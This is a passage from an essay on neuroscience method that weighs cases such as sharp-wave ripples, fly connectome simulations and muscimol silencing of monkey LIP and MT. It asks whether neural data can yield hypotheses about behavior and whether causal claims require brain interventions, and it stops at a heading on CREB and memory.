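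The theory implies that damage to the hippocampus should harm some kinds of navigation more than others. A rat only has to approach a goal it can see, but it has to work out the location of a hidden goal from landmarks. Richard Morris devised a task that tests the two separately, using a small platform in a pool of cloudy water. In 1982 Morris, O'Keefe and their colleagues compared rats with hippocampal damage to undamaged rats and to rats with damage only in the cortex. The rats with hippocampal damage were much worse at finding a platform hidden just below the surface, although they could swim to a visible one.

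The recordings came before the behavioral experiment here, but the hypothesis was only partly new. Edward Tolman had argued in 1948, from the way rats behaved in mazes, that they form "cognitive maps", and O'Keefe and Nadel took the term from him. The recordings added the idea that the hippocampus supplies the map, and a prediction about which tasks a rat would fail without it. Place cells thus gave researchers a reason to return to an existing behavioral hypothesis and a more precise way to test it.

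### Sharp-wave ripples

Sharp-wave ripples are a better example, because researchers described them as a pattern of activity before anyone knew what they were for. During a ripple, which lasts roughly a tenth of a second, many hippocampal cells fire together, usually while the animal is asleep or has paused. Place cells that fired in sequence along a recent route often fire again in the same order during a ripple, but much faster. This suggested that the brain replays recent experience while the animal appears to be doing nothing.

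Three groups tested this by changing the ripples. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues trained rats to remember which arms of a maze held food. While the rats rested after training, the experimenters detected each ripple as it began and cut it short with an electrical pulse. Control rats received the same pulses slightly later, outside the ripples, and learned better. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted ripples in awake rats that were learning to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped track. These rats did worse when they had to remember which outer arm they had visited last, but they could still learn to return to the center. In 2019 Antonio Fernández-Ruiz, Buzsáki and colleagues reported that long ripples were more common when a task required memory. They used light to lengthen ripples that had already begun, and the rats' memory in the maze improved. Setting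 off ripples at random moments did not help.

The 2009 result confirmed a neural mechanism for an idea psychologists already held. Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker had proposed in 1900 that memories need time to settle after learning, based on experiments in which people learned lists of syllables. The 2012 experiment comes closer to a new hypothesis about behavior, since a rat that pauses on a track gives little sign that the pause will affect its next choice. But psychologists had suspected since the 1930s that rats deliberate when they hesitate at a fork.

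Poeppel and Adolfi grant that the research on ripples ran partly from the inside out, but they object that ideas about psychological functions, rather than the timing of the ripples, drove the interpretation. The 2019 experiment is hard to reconcile with this objection because its prediction depended on a ripple's duration, which no behavioral experiment could have revealed. The prediction did need the concept of memory, which came from psychology. It also concerned only what ripples contribute to a rat's performance, not what procedure the rat follows to solve the maze.

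### Switching on neurons in flies

Experimenters who work on fruit flies can change the activity of neurons without first recording from them. Geneticists have bred thousands of lines of flies, each of which switches on an added gene only in a particular set of neurons. If the gene makes a channel that opens when warm, the experimenter can heat the fly to activate those neurons and watch what it does. Flood, Gorczyca and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Behavioral Screen to Identify Neurons Controlling Motor Programs*, tested 835 lines in this way to look for command neurons, which set off a complete, fixed action.

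Robie, Hirokawa and colleagues (2017) ran a far larger screen for *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Behavior*, filming about 400,000 flies from 2,204 lines in groups of roughly ten males and ten females. Software tracked the flies and sorted their movements into 14 behaviors, including walking, jumping, wing grooming and chasing. Activating neurons changed at least one behavioral measure in 98 percent of the lines, at a false discovery rate of 10 percent, so up to about a tenth of the differences they counted may be due to chance. In some lines the males chased up to 20 times more than normal, and in two lines the females spent more than a fifth of their time chasing.

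The team had chosen the 14 behaviors in advance by watching unaltered flies and consulting earlier descriptions of courtship. The screen could therefore link brain regions to chasing or grooming, but it was not designed to find behaviors that were not on the list. One result even favors studying behavior first. Measures that rose and fell together in unaltered flies usually did so under activation too. For example, activation rarely made males chase without also making them attempt to mate. Someone who had measured only unaltered flies would have found nearly the same groupings.

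In *Optogenetic dissection of descending behavioral control in Drosophila*, Cande, Namiki and colleagues (2018) used light to activate descending neurons in 130 fly lines. These neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The researchers did not choose the behaviors in advance or expect particular effects. Software then arranged about 700 million video images on a two-dimensional map, with similar movements close together.

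To detect an effect without naming a behavior, they measured the entropy of the flies' positions on the map. If *p*ᵢ is the share of time that flies spend in region *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Flies that divide their time equally among eight regions have an entropy of 3 bits. If the light confines them to two of those regions, again in equal shares, the entropy falls to 1 bit. A drop in entropy when the light comes on therefore shows that the neurons have narrowed the range of what the flies do, whatever they are doing.

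The light increased the time that flies spent in some region of the map in 119 of the 130 lines. The effect also depended on what a fly had been doing just before. In one line, flies that had been grooming tended to twitch slightly, while flies that had been standing still tended to stay still. Cande and colleagues knew of no published example of a single descending neuron that triggers different behaviors in different contexts. The result was therefore a new suggestion about how flies control their movements, and it came from a screen that used no list of behaviors.

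People still had to watch the videos to find out what each region of the map meant, and the map could miss things people already knew. A pair of large descending neurons, the giant fibers, makes a fly jump to escape. The jump takes about 30 milliseconds, which is too short for the analysis to detect, so the map showed only the running that flies did after they landed. A researcher who relied on the map alone would have concluded that the giant fibers make flies run.

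An activation screen can also link behaviors that researchers might otherwise study separately. *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression* (2015) reports a screen of 3,038 fly lines. Activation left males unable to interact normally in 815 lines and made them more aggressive in 19 of the others. In several of those 19, it also made males extend a wing, which is part of their courtship song. Buzsáki hopes to find connections like this one between fighting and courting, although the experimenters were looking for aggression neurons and already knew how to score aggression.

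Activation screens are not a good test of whether neural data can lead to hypotheses about behavior, because they are behavioral experiments themselves and produce the neural and behavioral findings at the same time. A connectome allows a cleaner test, because researchers can derive a prediction from it before observing any animal.

### A simulated fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a simulation of about 127,400 neurons. Let *v* be the height of a neuron's voltage above its resting level and *g* the input it is receiving, both in millivolts. The two change over time according to

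d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − *v*) / *T*  and  d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

where *T* is 20 milliseconds and *τ* is 5 milliseconds. Each time an upstream neuron fires, *g* changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells. The change is positive if the upstream neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. When *v* reaches 7 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest.

Because *g* fades much faster than *v* responds, a single pulse raises *v* by at most about 16 percent of what it adds to *g*. To make a resting neuron fire, one pulse would have to arrive through about 160 synapses (7 / (0.16 × 0.275)). Neurons in the model therefore usually fire only when many pulses add up. The team took nearly all the model's values from earlier work and left only one free parameter, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse.

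The researchers used the model mainly to study feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. They activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model and checked whether MN9 fired. It fired in every simulation with the real wiring but in only one of 100 with shuffled connection strengths, so the response depended on the details of the wiring.

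Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91 percent agreed with experiments. But 106 of these tests seem to come from a single screen in which most neurons had no effect. The researchers activated 106 types of neuron in real flies and watched for the proboscis to lift. The model had predicted lifting for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. Four of the other 95 types, for which it had predicted no effect, also caused lifting. The model was thus right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 percent. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that caused lifting, with one false alarm. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this screen was 84 percent.

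Many of those predictions concerned which neurons respond to a taste and have little bearing on behavior. Two results come closer to supporting the reply. One involves taste neurons named after a receptor they carry, Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons help attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but nobody had described their effect on the proboscis. In the model, they inhibited MN9. When Shiu and colleagues activated them with light in real flies, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution. The model also predicted that Ir94e neurons, unlike the neurons that detect bitter substances, would not block the response to strong sugar, and the experiment confirmed this.

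The other result concerns a fly's readiness to drink water, which researchers had linked only to the water-sensing neurons. In the model, water and sugar activated many of the same neurons and jointly increased the firing of MN9, so the team asked whether the sugar-sensing neurons also contribute to drinking. When they silenced the sugar-sensing neurons, fewer flies extended the proboscis to water.

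Both results meet all three conditions. The wiring data came first, they suggested a new hypothesis, and experiments then measured what flies did. The Ir94e hypothesis also went against what earlier work implied. Advocates of studying behavior first would point out that nobody knows exactly which substances activate the Ir94e neurons. The experiment shows that these neurons can make a fly refuse weak sugar, but not when a fly outside the laboratory would do so.

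The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which may work by releasing other neurons from inhibition. It missed Phantom because all its neurons are silent until something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself can have no effect. The model also failed to predict that another type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding. When the team reduced the expression of a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, a class of chemical messenger, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, so Usnea probably acts through signals that a map of synapses doesn't include.

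The model also recovered the main parts of a circuit for grooming the antennae, starting only from the sensory neurons and the neurons that leave the brain. This is a good check on the method but not a discovery about behavior, because *A neural command circuit for grooming movement control* had already described the circuit in 2015, after a screen of more than 1,500 fly lines for flies that groomed their antennae.

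### Later predictions from wiring

The feeding circuit suited the first simulation because its motor neurons are in the brain. Walking depends on descending neurons, which were incomplete in the images Shiu and colleagues used. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2025) presents the first connectome to join an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, so researchers can now trace pathways from the senses to the legs and wings.

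Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, review the predictions made from such maps. Their best example for the reply concerns how flies see objects about the size of another fly. The connectome showed that neurons called TuTuA come in two subtypes, each of which inhibits one of two visual pathways and receives input from the other. This suggested a switch between the pathways. The switch was also wired to neurons involved in aggression, which implied that an aggressive state should change how the fly uses what it sees. In later experiments, researchers induced aggression with light and found that it did depend on the switch. The hypothesis was specific and came from the wiring, and the test measured behavior, so this is also a case where neural data led to a hypothesis about behavior that held up.

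Another hypothesis in the review has not been fully tested. A visual neuron called LT52 receives signals from the front legs and appears to inhibit cells that steer the fly toward small objects. Researchers have proposed that LT52 stops a grooming fly from turning toward its own leg. The hypothesis is appealing because an ordinary observer would not think to ask why a fly doesn't chase its own leg. Recordings are consistent with it, but nobody has yet reported the decisive experiment, which would be to silence LT52 and see whether grooming flies start turning toward their legs.

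Other work has not measured behavior. *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* (2026) tested a prediction that certain neurons boost the giant fibers' output. The experimenters recorded from the muscles of five flies and stimulated the giant fibers so weakly that the jump and flight muscles responded only about 20 percent of the time. When they also activated the neurons in question with light, the muscles responded nearly every time. The result makes it plausible that these neurons help a fly escape, but testing that would require flies that are free to jump.

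### Mirror neurons

In 1992 researchers described cells in a monkey's premotor cortex, an area that helps prepare movements. The cells fired both when the monkey performed an action and when it watched someone else perform it. This finding led to the ambitious hypothesis that these mirror neurons let the monkey understand the other individual's action, and many came to believe it.

Krakauer and colleagues trace the error to a step in the reasoning. A cell's firing while the monkey acts indicates the monkey's own goal, and the same cell fires when the monkey watches another individual pursue that goal. From this, researchers concluded that the monkey understood the other's intention. But the experiments used behavior only to make the neurons fire, and didn't include a task that would distinguish a monkey with this understanding from one without it. A suitable task might let the monkey see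 someone reach for one of two objects and then reward it for acting on what that person was about to do.

Krakauer and his colleagues cite a 2009 review by Gregory Hickok, who found that the ability of patients with brain damage to understand actions did not depend on the proposed mirror neuron system in the way the theory requires. The mirror neuron hypothesis therefore fails the last condition of the test. The fly researchers also started from neural data, but they ran the behavioral experiment. The original mirror neuron recordings did not prevent anyone from doing the same, so the case is a warning about how researchers treated the hypothesis afterward.

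### The worm connectome

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its connectome, or wiring diagram, since 1986, so it should be an easy case for the reply. Yet in a 2012 debate the neuroscientist Tony Movshon said that the connectome by itself had "not explained anything", though he allowed that many people had used it as a base for elegant experiments. Poeppel and Adolfi, who quote him, agree that a wiring diagram helps with questions about function only when researchers already have hypotheses about function.

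Since then, the worm's wiring has led to at least one prediction about behavior that held up. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2017), Gang Yan and colleagues used control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs, to calculate which neurons' loss would reduce the worm's control over its muscles. Earlier experiments had already tied most of these neurons to movement, but one, called PDB, had no known role. When they destroyed PDB with a laser, the worms' large body bends lost part of their normal bias toward one side. This meets the conditions, but it is a modest discovery about how worms bend and falls far short of explaining their behavior.

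Other findings support Movshon. Shiu and colleagues note that wiring alone does not predict well how activity spreads through a worm's nervous system, probably because worm neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still treats the relationship between wiring, brain function and behavior as an open question. It uses a simulation to propose, for example, that the worm's locomotion circuits synchronize in much the same way whatever input they receive. This hypothesis is untested, and the experiment suggested in the paper would measure neural activity.

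Having a complete connectome does not explain the contrast with the fly. The simulation of the fly's brain also included predictions about which neurons excite and which inhibit, and it started from sensory neurons that researchers had already identified by the tastes they respond to. Even then, it failed where signals travel outside the synapses. Kyllmann and Keesey, who are enthusiastic about connectomes, call them necessary but not sufficient for understanding how a nervous system works.

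### How much did earlier behavioral knowledge contribute?

Every success so far drew on earlier knowledge of behavior, as one would expect from Poeppel and Adolfi's objection about background knowledge. O'Keefe and Nadel had Tolman's concept of cognitive maps. The fly researchers chose feeding because others had already identified many of the neurons involved. They could treat the firing of MN9 as a prediction about behavior only because they knew which part of the proboscis it lifts. The TuTuA prediction made sense because researchers already knew that flies fight and roughly which neurons make them fight.

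The researchers used this knowledge to decide what to measure, but in the best cases the hypothesis did not come from it. Nothing in the study of proboscis extension implied that the Ir94e neurons suppress it. If knowing what to measure were enough to credit behavioral research with the hypothesis, no case could count against the claim that behavior must be studied first, since nobody can test a hypothesis about behavior without measuring some behavior. The claim would then not help a laboratory decide what to do first.

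The objection is more persuasive as an account of why some neural findings helped explain behavior and others did not. Researchers had a simple, reliable measure of feeding in flies and could check dozens of predictions against it. They had no accepted measure of whether a monkey understands an action, and the mirror neuron hypothesis went untested for years. The worm fits this account less well, because biologists have also studied its movements closely. The slow progress in explaining its behavior may have more to do with chemical signals than with any neglect of behavior.

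Published successes also give a poor idea of how often neural data mislead, because researchers seldom report the hypotheses that a recording suggested and an experiment then ruled out. The fly simulation study is unusual because it includes a count of the failures, but its 84 percent figure applies only to two well-studied circuits in one species.

None of these cases refutes the 2017 paper's closing claim that a behavior needs independent, detailed study before anyone explains its neural basis, because in each case someone had already studied the behavior or a similar one. They do weaken the idea that new hypotheses about a behavior should come mainly from studying it. Once researchers can describe a behavior and measure it reliably, a connectome or a recording can be the better source of the next hypothesis. A laboratory that works on fly feeding would be sensible to run the simulation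 before designing another taste experiment, but a laboratory interested in a behavior that nobody has measured carefully should still start by measuring it.

The successes concern which neurons or signals influence a response, such as whether sugar-sensing neurons contribute to drinking. None of them revealed a procedure comparable to Jeffress's delay lines and coincidence detectors, so they weaken the claim that behavior must be studied first less than one might conclude from the numbers. The dopamine recordings that Whittington and Dorrell cite come closer, because they helped to show that the brain uses temporal-difference learning, but computer scientists had already devised that procedure. All of these cases are consistent with Krakauer's remark in 2026 that neuroscience has few good examples of recovering an algorithm from the tissue.

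## Do causal claims require intervention in the brain?

To find out whether sugar-sensing neurons help a fly drink, Shiu and colleagues silenced the neurons and watched the fly. Many neuroscientists would reply to the behavior-first argument that researchers can answer such causal questions only by intervening in the brain. Behavioral tests may show that an animal adds up evidence before it decides, but not which part of its brain does the adding. Recordings narrow the search to areas whose activity varies with the decision, but an area that makes the decision can look the same in a recording as one that only receives a copy of it.

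### Causes and interventions

The reply relies on an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward set out in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. The intervention alone must set the value of X, overriding its usual causes. It must not affect Y except through X, and it must not be correlated with other causes of Y. A drug that silences one brain area but also makes the animal drowsy fails this test, because drowsiness could impair the animal's performance even if the area played no role in the task.

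Researchers who build causal models write do(X) for setting X rather than observing it. Suppose area A determines whether an animal goes left or right, each half the time, and sends a copy of its signal to area B, which has no influence on the movement. In a recording, B is active when the animal goes right and silent when it goes left, so P(right | B active) = 1. If an experimenter switches B on at random moments, the animal still goes right only half the time, so P(right | do(B active)) = 0.5.

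*Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation* gives a strong version of the reply, that interventions are "the only thing that enables inferences in causal models". This is too strong if it means interventions in the brain. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, argue that causal inference depends on randomization, whatever the experimental technique. In their example, an experimenter plays sounds from random positions to a marmoset and records from its auditory pathway. Because the positions are random, the experimenter can conclude that they cause both the neural responses and the marmoset's choices. But the experiment shows only a correlation between the responses and the choices, because the experimenter randomized neither.

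Behavioral researchers who vary a stimulus at random are already intervening. They can learn from this which features of the stimulus affect an animal's choices, but not which neurons do. Interventions in the brain have a similar limit. If an experimenter uses light to randomize the firing of neurons that run from area A to area B, and the animal's behavior changes, then those neurons influence the behavior. But the effect may not pass through B, because the light may have indirectly changed activity somewhere else.

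### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

In logic, X is necessary for Y if Y never happens without X, and sufficient if Y always happens with X. When experimenters call a circuit necessary because silencing it stops a behavior, or sufficient because activating it starts one, they are claiming much less, since they test certain animals on a certain task and leave the rest of the brain working. For example, researchers can change the direction of motion a monkey perceives by altering the responses of direction-selective neurons, but the monkey could not report that direction without the brain areas that control its eyes or hands.

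The control of eye movements shows how much the two meanings can differ. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a primer on silencing and lesion techniques, reports that electrical stimulation of either structure quickly moves the eyes. It also reports that permanently removing one causes only a passing deficit, while removing both causes a lasting one. Each structure therefore appears sufficient and neither is strictly necessary, but it would be a mistake to conclude that neither contributes.

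Alex Gomez-Marin, who co-wrote *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, objected to this vocabulary in a book chapter, also from 2017, on whether necessity and sufficiency are themselves necessary and sufficient for explaining behavior. He argues that neuroscientists promise to understand the brain and then settle for establishing counterfactual dependencies, which are facts about what the animal would have done if a circuit had been on or off. He considers it misleading at best to say that a "necessary and sufficient" circuit explains a behavior. The eye movement case supports his objection to the wording. But his main complaint is that people treat interventions as explanations, which is a separate issue from whether interventions reveal causes.

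### Silencing two areas of monkey cortex

The strongest case for the reply comes from research on how monkeys judge motion. According to a leading theory, a monkey watching a noisy moving pattern adds up the evidence for each direction and decides when the total is large enough. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), toward the back of the brain, seemed to track this running total, because their firing rate rose while the monkey watched and rose faster when the motion was stronger. Huk, Katz and Yates (2017), in *The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area in (the Study of) Decision Making*, describe two decades in which researchers used LIP recordings to inform their ideas about decisions and used those ideas to interpret the recordings.

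In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues compared the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) with the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to visual motion. Two monkeys watched a patch of drifting and flickering stripes for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report the overall direction. The researchers first recorded from both areas and calculated each neuron's "choice probability". To do this, they sorted trials with identical stimuli by the monkey's choice. The choice probability is the chance that a neural response picked at random from one group is larger than one picked at random from the other. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's activity is unrelated to the choice, and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

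Anyone who had only the recordings would have expected LIP to matter more. Katz and colleagues then injected each area with muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells but not the fibers passing between them. Electrodes beside the injection confirmed that the neurons had gone quiet. To measure the effect on the monkeys' judgments, the researchers fitted a curve to the choices:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*x* − *α*)))

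Here *P* is the probability that the monkey chooses a given target, *x* is the strength of the motion toward it, *α* is the monkey's bias and *β* is its sensitivity to motion. Silencing MT reduced sensitivity by 68.5 percent over six sessions. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7 percent over 21 sessions, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change, and didn't detectably change the bias.

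For example, suppose an unbiased monkey has a sensitivity of 2 and sees motion of strength 1. It chooses correctly 88 percent of the time. A 68.5 percent drop in sensitivity lowers its accuracy to 65 percent, while a 3.7 percent drop lowers it only to 87 percent.

Silencing MT had no effect when the researchers moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys less alert. The LIP injections did affect a different task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. The monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the injection about 9 percent less often, and their eye movements toward that side became less accurate. To check whether LIP in the other hemisphere was compensating, the researchers ran six more sessions with both targets on the affected side, and again found no clear change.

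Katz and colleagues did not assign sessions to muscimol at random, and they knew which sessions used it. This weakness matters less for LIP than it might, because saline injections and sham procedures there gave much the same results as muscimol. A bigger difficulty is that stimulating LIP in an earlier experiment had slightly biased monkeys' choices. Katz and colleagues answered that an electric current also activates connected areas. They concluded that decision-related activity in LIP may be feedback from elsewhere in the brain, and that a strong correlation between neural activity and a decision is poor evidence that the activity helps produce the decision.

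Their experiment came out seven months before the 2017 paper, so it is relevant to the behavior-first argument but isn't a reply to it. It also casts more doubt on recording than on behavioral analysis, because the theory that monkeys add up evidence could be true whether or not LIP does the adding.

### Compensation by other areas

Six years later, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) reported a different result. Jeurissen and colleagues suspected that the rest of the brain had made up for the loss of LIP. They first mapped the relevant neurons in four monkeys and found them spread over 6 to 10 mm from front to back, whereas Katz and colleagues had estimated that they silenced a sphere about 5 mm across. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced roughly one and a half times that volume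 and followed the monkeys' choices trial by trial.

In the first 100 trials after the first injection, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the injection less often. The bias then faded and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in sessions on later days. The neurons were still silent, so the recovery was not due to the drug wearing off. Two of the monkeys still neglected treats on the affected side when the researchers tested them at the end of a session. Some other part of the brain, or a spared part of LIP, had apparently taken over for this task.

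An average over a whole session can hide an effect this brief, and the typical session in the earlier study lasted about 400 trials. But Katz and colleagues looked for changes within and between sessions and found none, so the larger injections probably account for more of the difference. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review about the auditory cortex, describes the trade-off in choosing how much tissue to silence. If experimenters silence too little, the spared tissue may be enough for the task, but silencing too much may affect neighboring areas and exaggerate the deficit.

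The position of the stimulus may also matter. Katz and colleagues had put a target, but not the motion, in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered, and they mentioned this as a gap. Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions also plays crucial role in decision making* describes a later experiment in which monkeys judged visual patterns worse while part of LIP was silenced and recovered when the drug wore off.

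LIP therefore seems to influence some perceptual decisions, and Jeurissen and colleagues warn that finding no effect in an experiment doesn't rule out a causal role. It is much less clear what LIP contributes. They found a consistent change in bias but not in sensitivity. This would make sense if LIP affects how attractive each option is. It would also make sense if LIP adds up evidence, because the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both options.

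### Temporary silencing and permanent lesions

Compensation can make an important area look unimportant. Suddenly silencing an area can also make it look more important than it is, because the disturbance can spread to areas that don't normally depend on it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in rats and songbirds.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own precise way of doing it. The same laboratory had found that rats could still perform this skill after permanent damage to the motor cortex. But when Otchy and colleagues injected a small amount of muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance collapsed. They later destroyed the motor cortex in one of these rats, and ten days afterward the rat performed as well as before.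 Activating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, although the light was too weak to make a resting rat move.

An adult male zebra finch sings a fixed courtship song. The brain area HVC controls the song's timing and receives input from another area, Nif. Five birds with permanent damage to Nif sang their normal songs when they resumed singing two days later. Five other birds received the drug muscimol in Nif and began to sing within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. The drug had not leaked into HVC, since injections slightly closer to HVC had no effect.

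Otchy and colleagues then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds where they destroyed most of Nif, activity in HVC dropped at once and some of the first songs were badly distorted. The background activity recovered within hours, and the songs were back to normal by the second day.

A simulation suggested how this could happen. The researchers modelled HVC as a chain of neurons in which each one triggers the next with some help from Nif. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron needs 10 units of input to fire and receives 8 from the previous neuron and 3 from Nif. If Nif suddenly goes silent, 8 units are not enough and the song stops there. Neurons tend to become more excitable when they have been too quiet for a while, a form of self-regulation called homeostasis. Once this neuron needs only 7 units, the chain can run without Nif. Before they recovered,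 both the simulated songs and the real birds' songs were slower and often broke off early.

The paper calls an area "permissive" if a behavior suffers when the area's activity suddenly stops, even though the area supplies none of the information the behavior needs. It calls an area "instructive" if the area supplies information or computation that the animal can't get elsewhere. On this account, Nif is permissive for adult song. It is probably instructive for something else, since young birds need it to learn a song by imitation.

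*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations* points out that behavior can recover after a lesion either because the area was never directly involved or because another area took over its work. Recovery therefore does not always mean that the area was merely permissive. The finches are good evidence that the lesioned area was never directly involved, because the birds regained their own particular songs without any practice.

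The evidence from mice is harder to interpret. In 2018 Kate Hong and colleagues trained mice to sweep their whiskers forward, feel for an object and respond with a lever. Silencing the whisker area of the cortex with light impaired the mice. Destroying it did too, but those mice had fully recovered by the next session. Mice whose whisker area was destroyed before training learned the task normally. So mice can detect an object without the whisker area. But recovery depended on experience with the task, and mice that returned to it early recovered sooner. Another structure may have learned to do what the whisker area normally does, so intact mice may still use the whisker area for the task.

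### Making interventions easier to interpret

In *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (2018), Steffen Wolff and Bence Ölveczky, two of the researchers behind the rat and songbird experiments, review the assumptions that such experiments rely on. They warn that the results are especially hard to interpret when a function is distributed over a large network. Jazayeri and Afraz suggest one reason by imagining a Martian who studies a clock by moving its atoms one at a time. The Martian would learn more by turning a whole cogwheel, because the atoms of a cogwheel normally move together.

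Groups of neurons have similar constraints. Suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate while an animal performs a task. A plot of one rate against the other is then a diagonal line. Jazayeri and Afraz call the set of patterns that occur naturally during a task the "intrinsic manifold". Raising both neurons from 10 pulses a second to 20 keeps them on the line. Silencing one while the other continues at 10 creates a combination that the rest of the brain has never received. Jazayeri and Afraz propose that experimenters first record the natural patterns and then produce changes that stay within them.

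This would avoid some of the crudest disturbances, but not all of them. If a third neuron normally fires at the same rate as the other two, it will still fire at 10 when they jump to 20, so the pattern across all three is unnatural. Jazayeri and Afraz recognize this, and the mismatch also makes the experiment informative, since it separates the chosen neurons from everything they usually vary with. The method is also technically difficult. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes it as an emerging challenge.

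Another approach is to combine recording with silencing. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex are represented in different local field potential bands* compares how well signals in two visual areas predicted four monkeys' choices before and after the experimenters stopped the local neurons from firing. The signals were local field potentials, slow changes in voltage that partly reflect input from other areas. If a signal still predicts the choice when the local neurons are silent, it can't depend on their firing. A comparison like this could directly test Katz and colleagues' suggestion that the decision signals in LIP might be feedback.

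### What interventions need from behavioral work

Krakauer and colleagues grant that neural interventions test causality, so none of this contradicts them. The reply does show that behavioral analysis has limits on its own. No behavioral test would have revealed that motion judgments depend so heavily on MT, or that a finch can sing without Nif. Those who favor studying behavior first can accept this, since the dispute is about when to intervene and what else a researcher needs to know.

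Researchers seem to need to know a good deal about the behavior to do these experiments. Jazayeri and Afraz define natural patterns of activity relative to a task, so an experimenter has to choose the task before looking for the patterns. They also call causal experiments incomplete without clear hypotheses about the possible behavioral outcomes. They give the example of removing a transistor from a radio and hearing more noise. Concluding that a type of neuron controls reaction time because animals react more slowly without it would be as rash as concluding that the transistor's job is to reduce noise.

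Poor observation can lead to worse mistakes. Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano (2021), in *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior in Animal Research*, describe a case in which one of them activated certain cells in the hippocampus of mice. The mice became less aggressive toward intruders, which suggested that the cells inhibit aggression. But a marker of neural activity showed a pattern typical of seizures, and when the experimenters rewatched the videos, they saw that some of the mice had been having mild seizures during the encounters. The intervention did change the mice's behavior, but "reduced aggression" was a misleading description of the change.

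In another of their examples, animals learned to expect an electric shock from the floor after a sound. Some clung to the wall until the sound stopped. They hung there motionless, so software would probably have scored them as frozen with fear.

Lewis and colleagues identify a logical error behind many claims about circuits. If a circuit controls aggression, changing its activity should change aggression. But seeing that change doesn't prove that the circuit controls aggression, since pain, sleepiness or a seizure could also change it. They recommend that researchers watch their animals, report what the animals did separately from what it might mean, and try several tasks before claiming that a circuit has a specific function. They make an exception for some medical research. If a treatment safely reduces cocaine use, it may not matter much whether it works through motivation or attention.

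These recommendations are much less demanding than the behavior-first argument. A laboratory could follow them without first working out the procedure an animal uses to solve a task, and it could run the extra behavioral tests after the intervention. Interventions therefore need good behavioral measurement, but not necessarily a complete behavioral analysis beforehand.

More ambitious conclusions do require a theory of the behavior. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, a study of the superior colliculus, starts from the theory that an animal adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. When the researchers silenced part of the colliculus on one side, the animals' choices and reaction times fitted a model in which the threshold for choosing the affected side had risen by 31.9 percent. They took this as evidence that the colliculus detects when the total has reached the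 threshold.

A simplified version of the model shows why reaction times matter. If the evidence is pure noise, the running total is equally likely to go up or down at each step, so its average value when the animal decides is zero. If the threshold for the affected side then rises from 1 to 1.319 while the other stays at 1, the probability *p* of choosing the affected side satisfies 1.319*p* − (1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.43. A steady bias in the evidence toward the other side could produce the same drop, but it would leave choices to the two sides equally fast on average, whereas a higher threshold makes choices to the affected side slower.

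A researcher who only counted choices would see a bias in both cases and could not tell them apart. Psychologists developed models of this kind from choices and reaction times long before anyone used them to interpret the effects of silencing the colliculus.

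## Does being able to control a behavior explain it?

The researchers who silenced part of the superior colliculus needed a psychological model to say what the silencing had done. John Bickle, a philosopher at Mississippi State University, thinks neuroscientists can eventually do without that kind of help. In his 2003 book on what he calls "ruthless reductionism", he argued that psychology helps researchers work out where in the brain to look. But in his view, once they can reliably change an animal's behavior by changing a molecule inside particular neurons, they have their explanation, and the psychological account adds nothing to it. Krakauer and colleagues liken this outlook to the biologist Jacques Monod's claim that whatever is true for the bacterium is true for the elephant.

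If Bickle is right, the claim about explanation is false, because showing that a molecule or circuit causes a behavior would be enough to explain it.

### CREB and long-term memory

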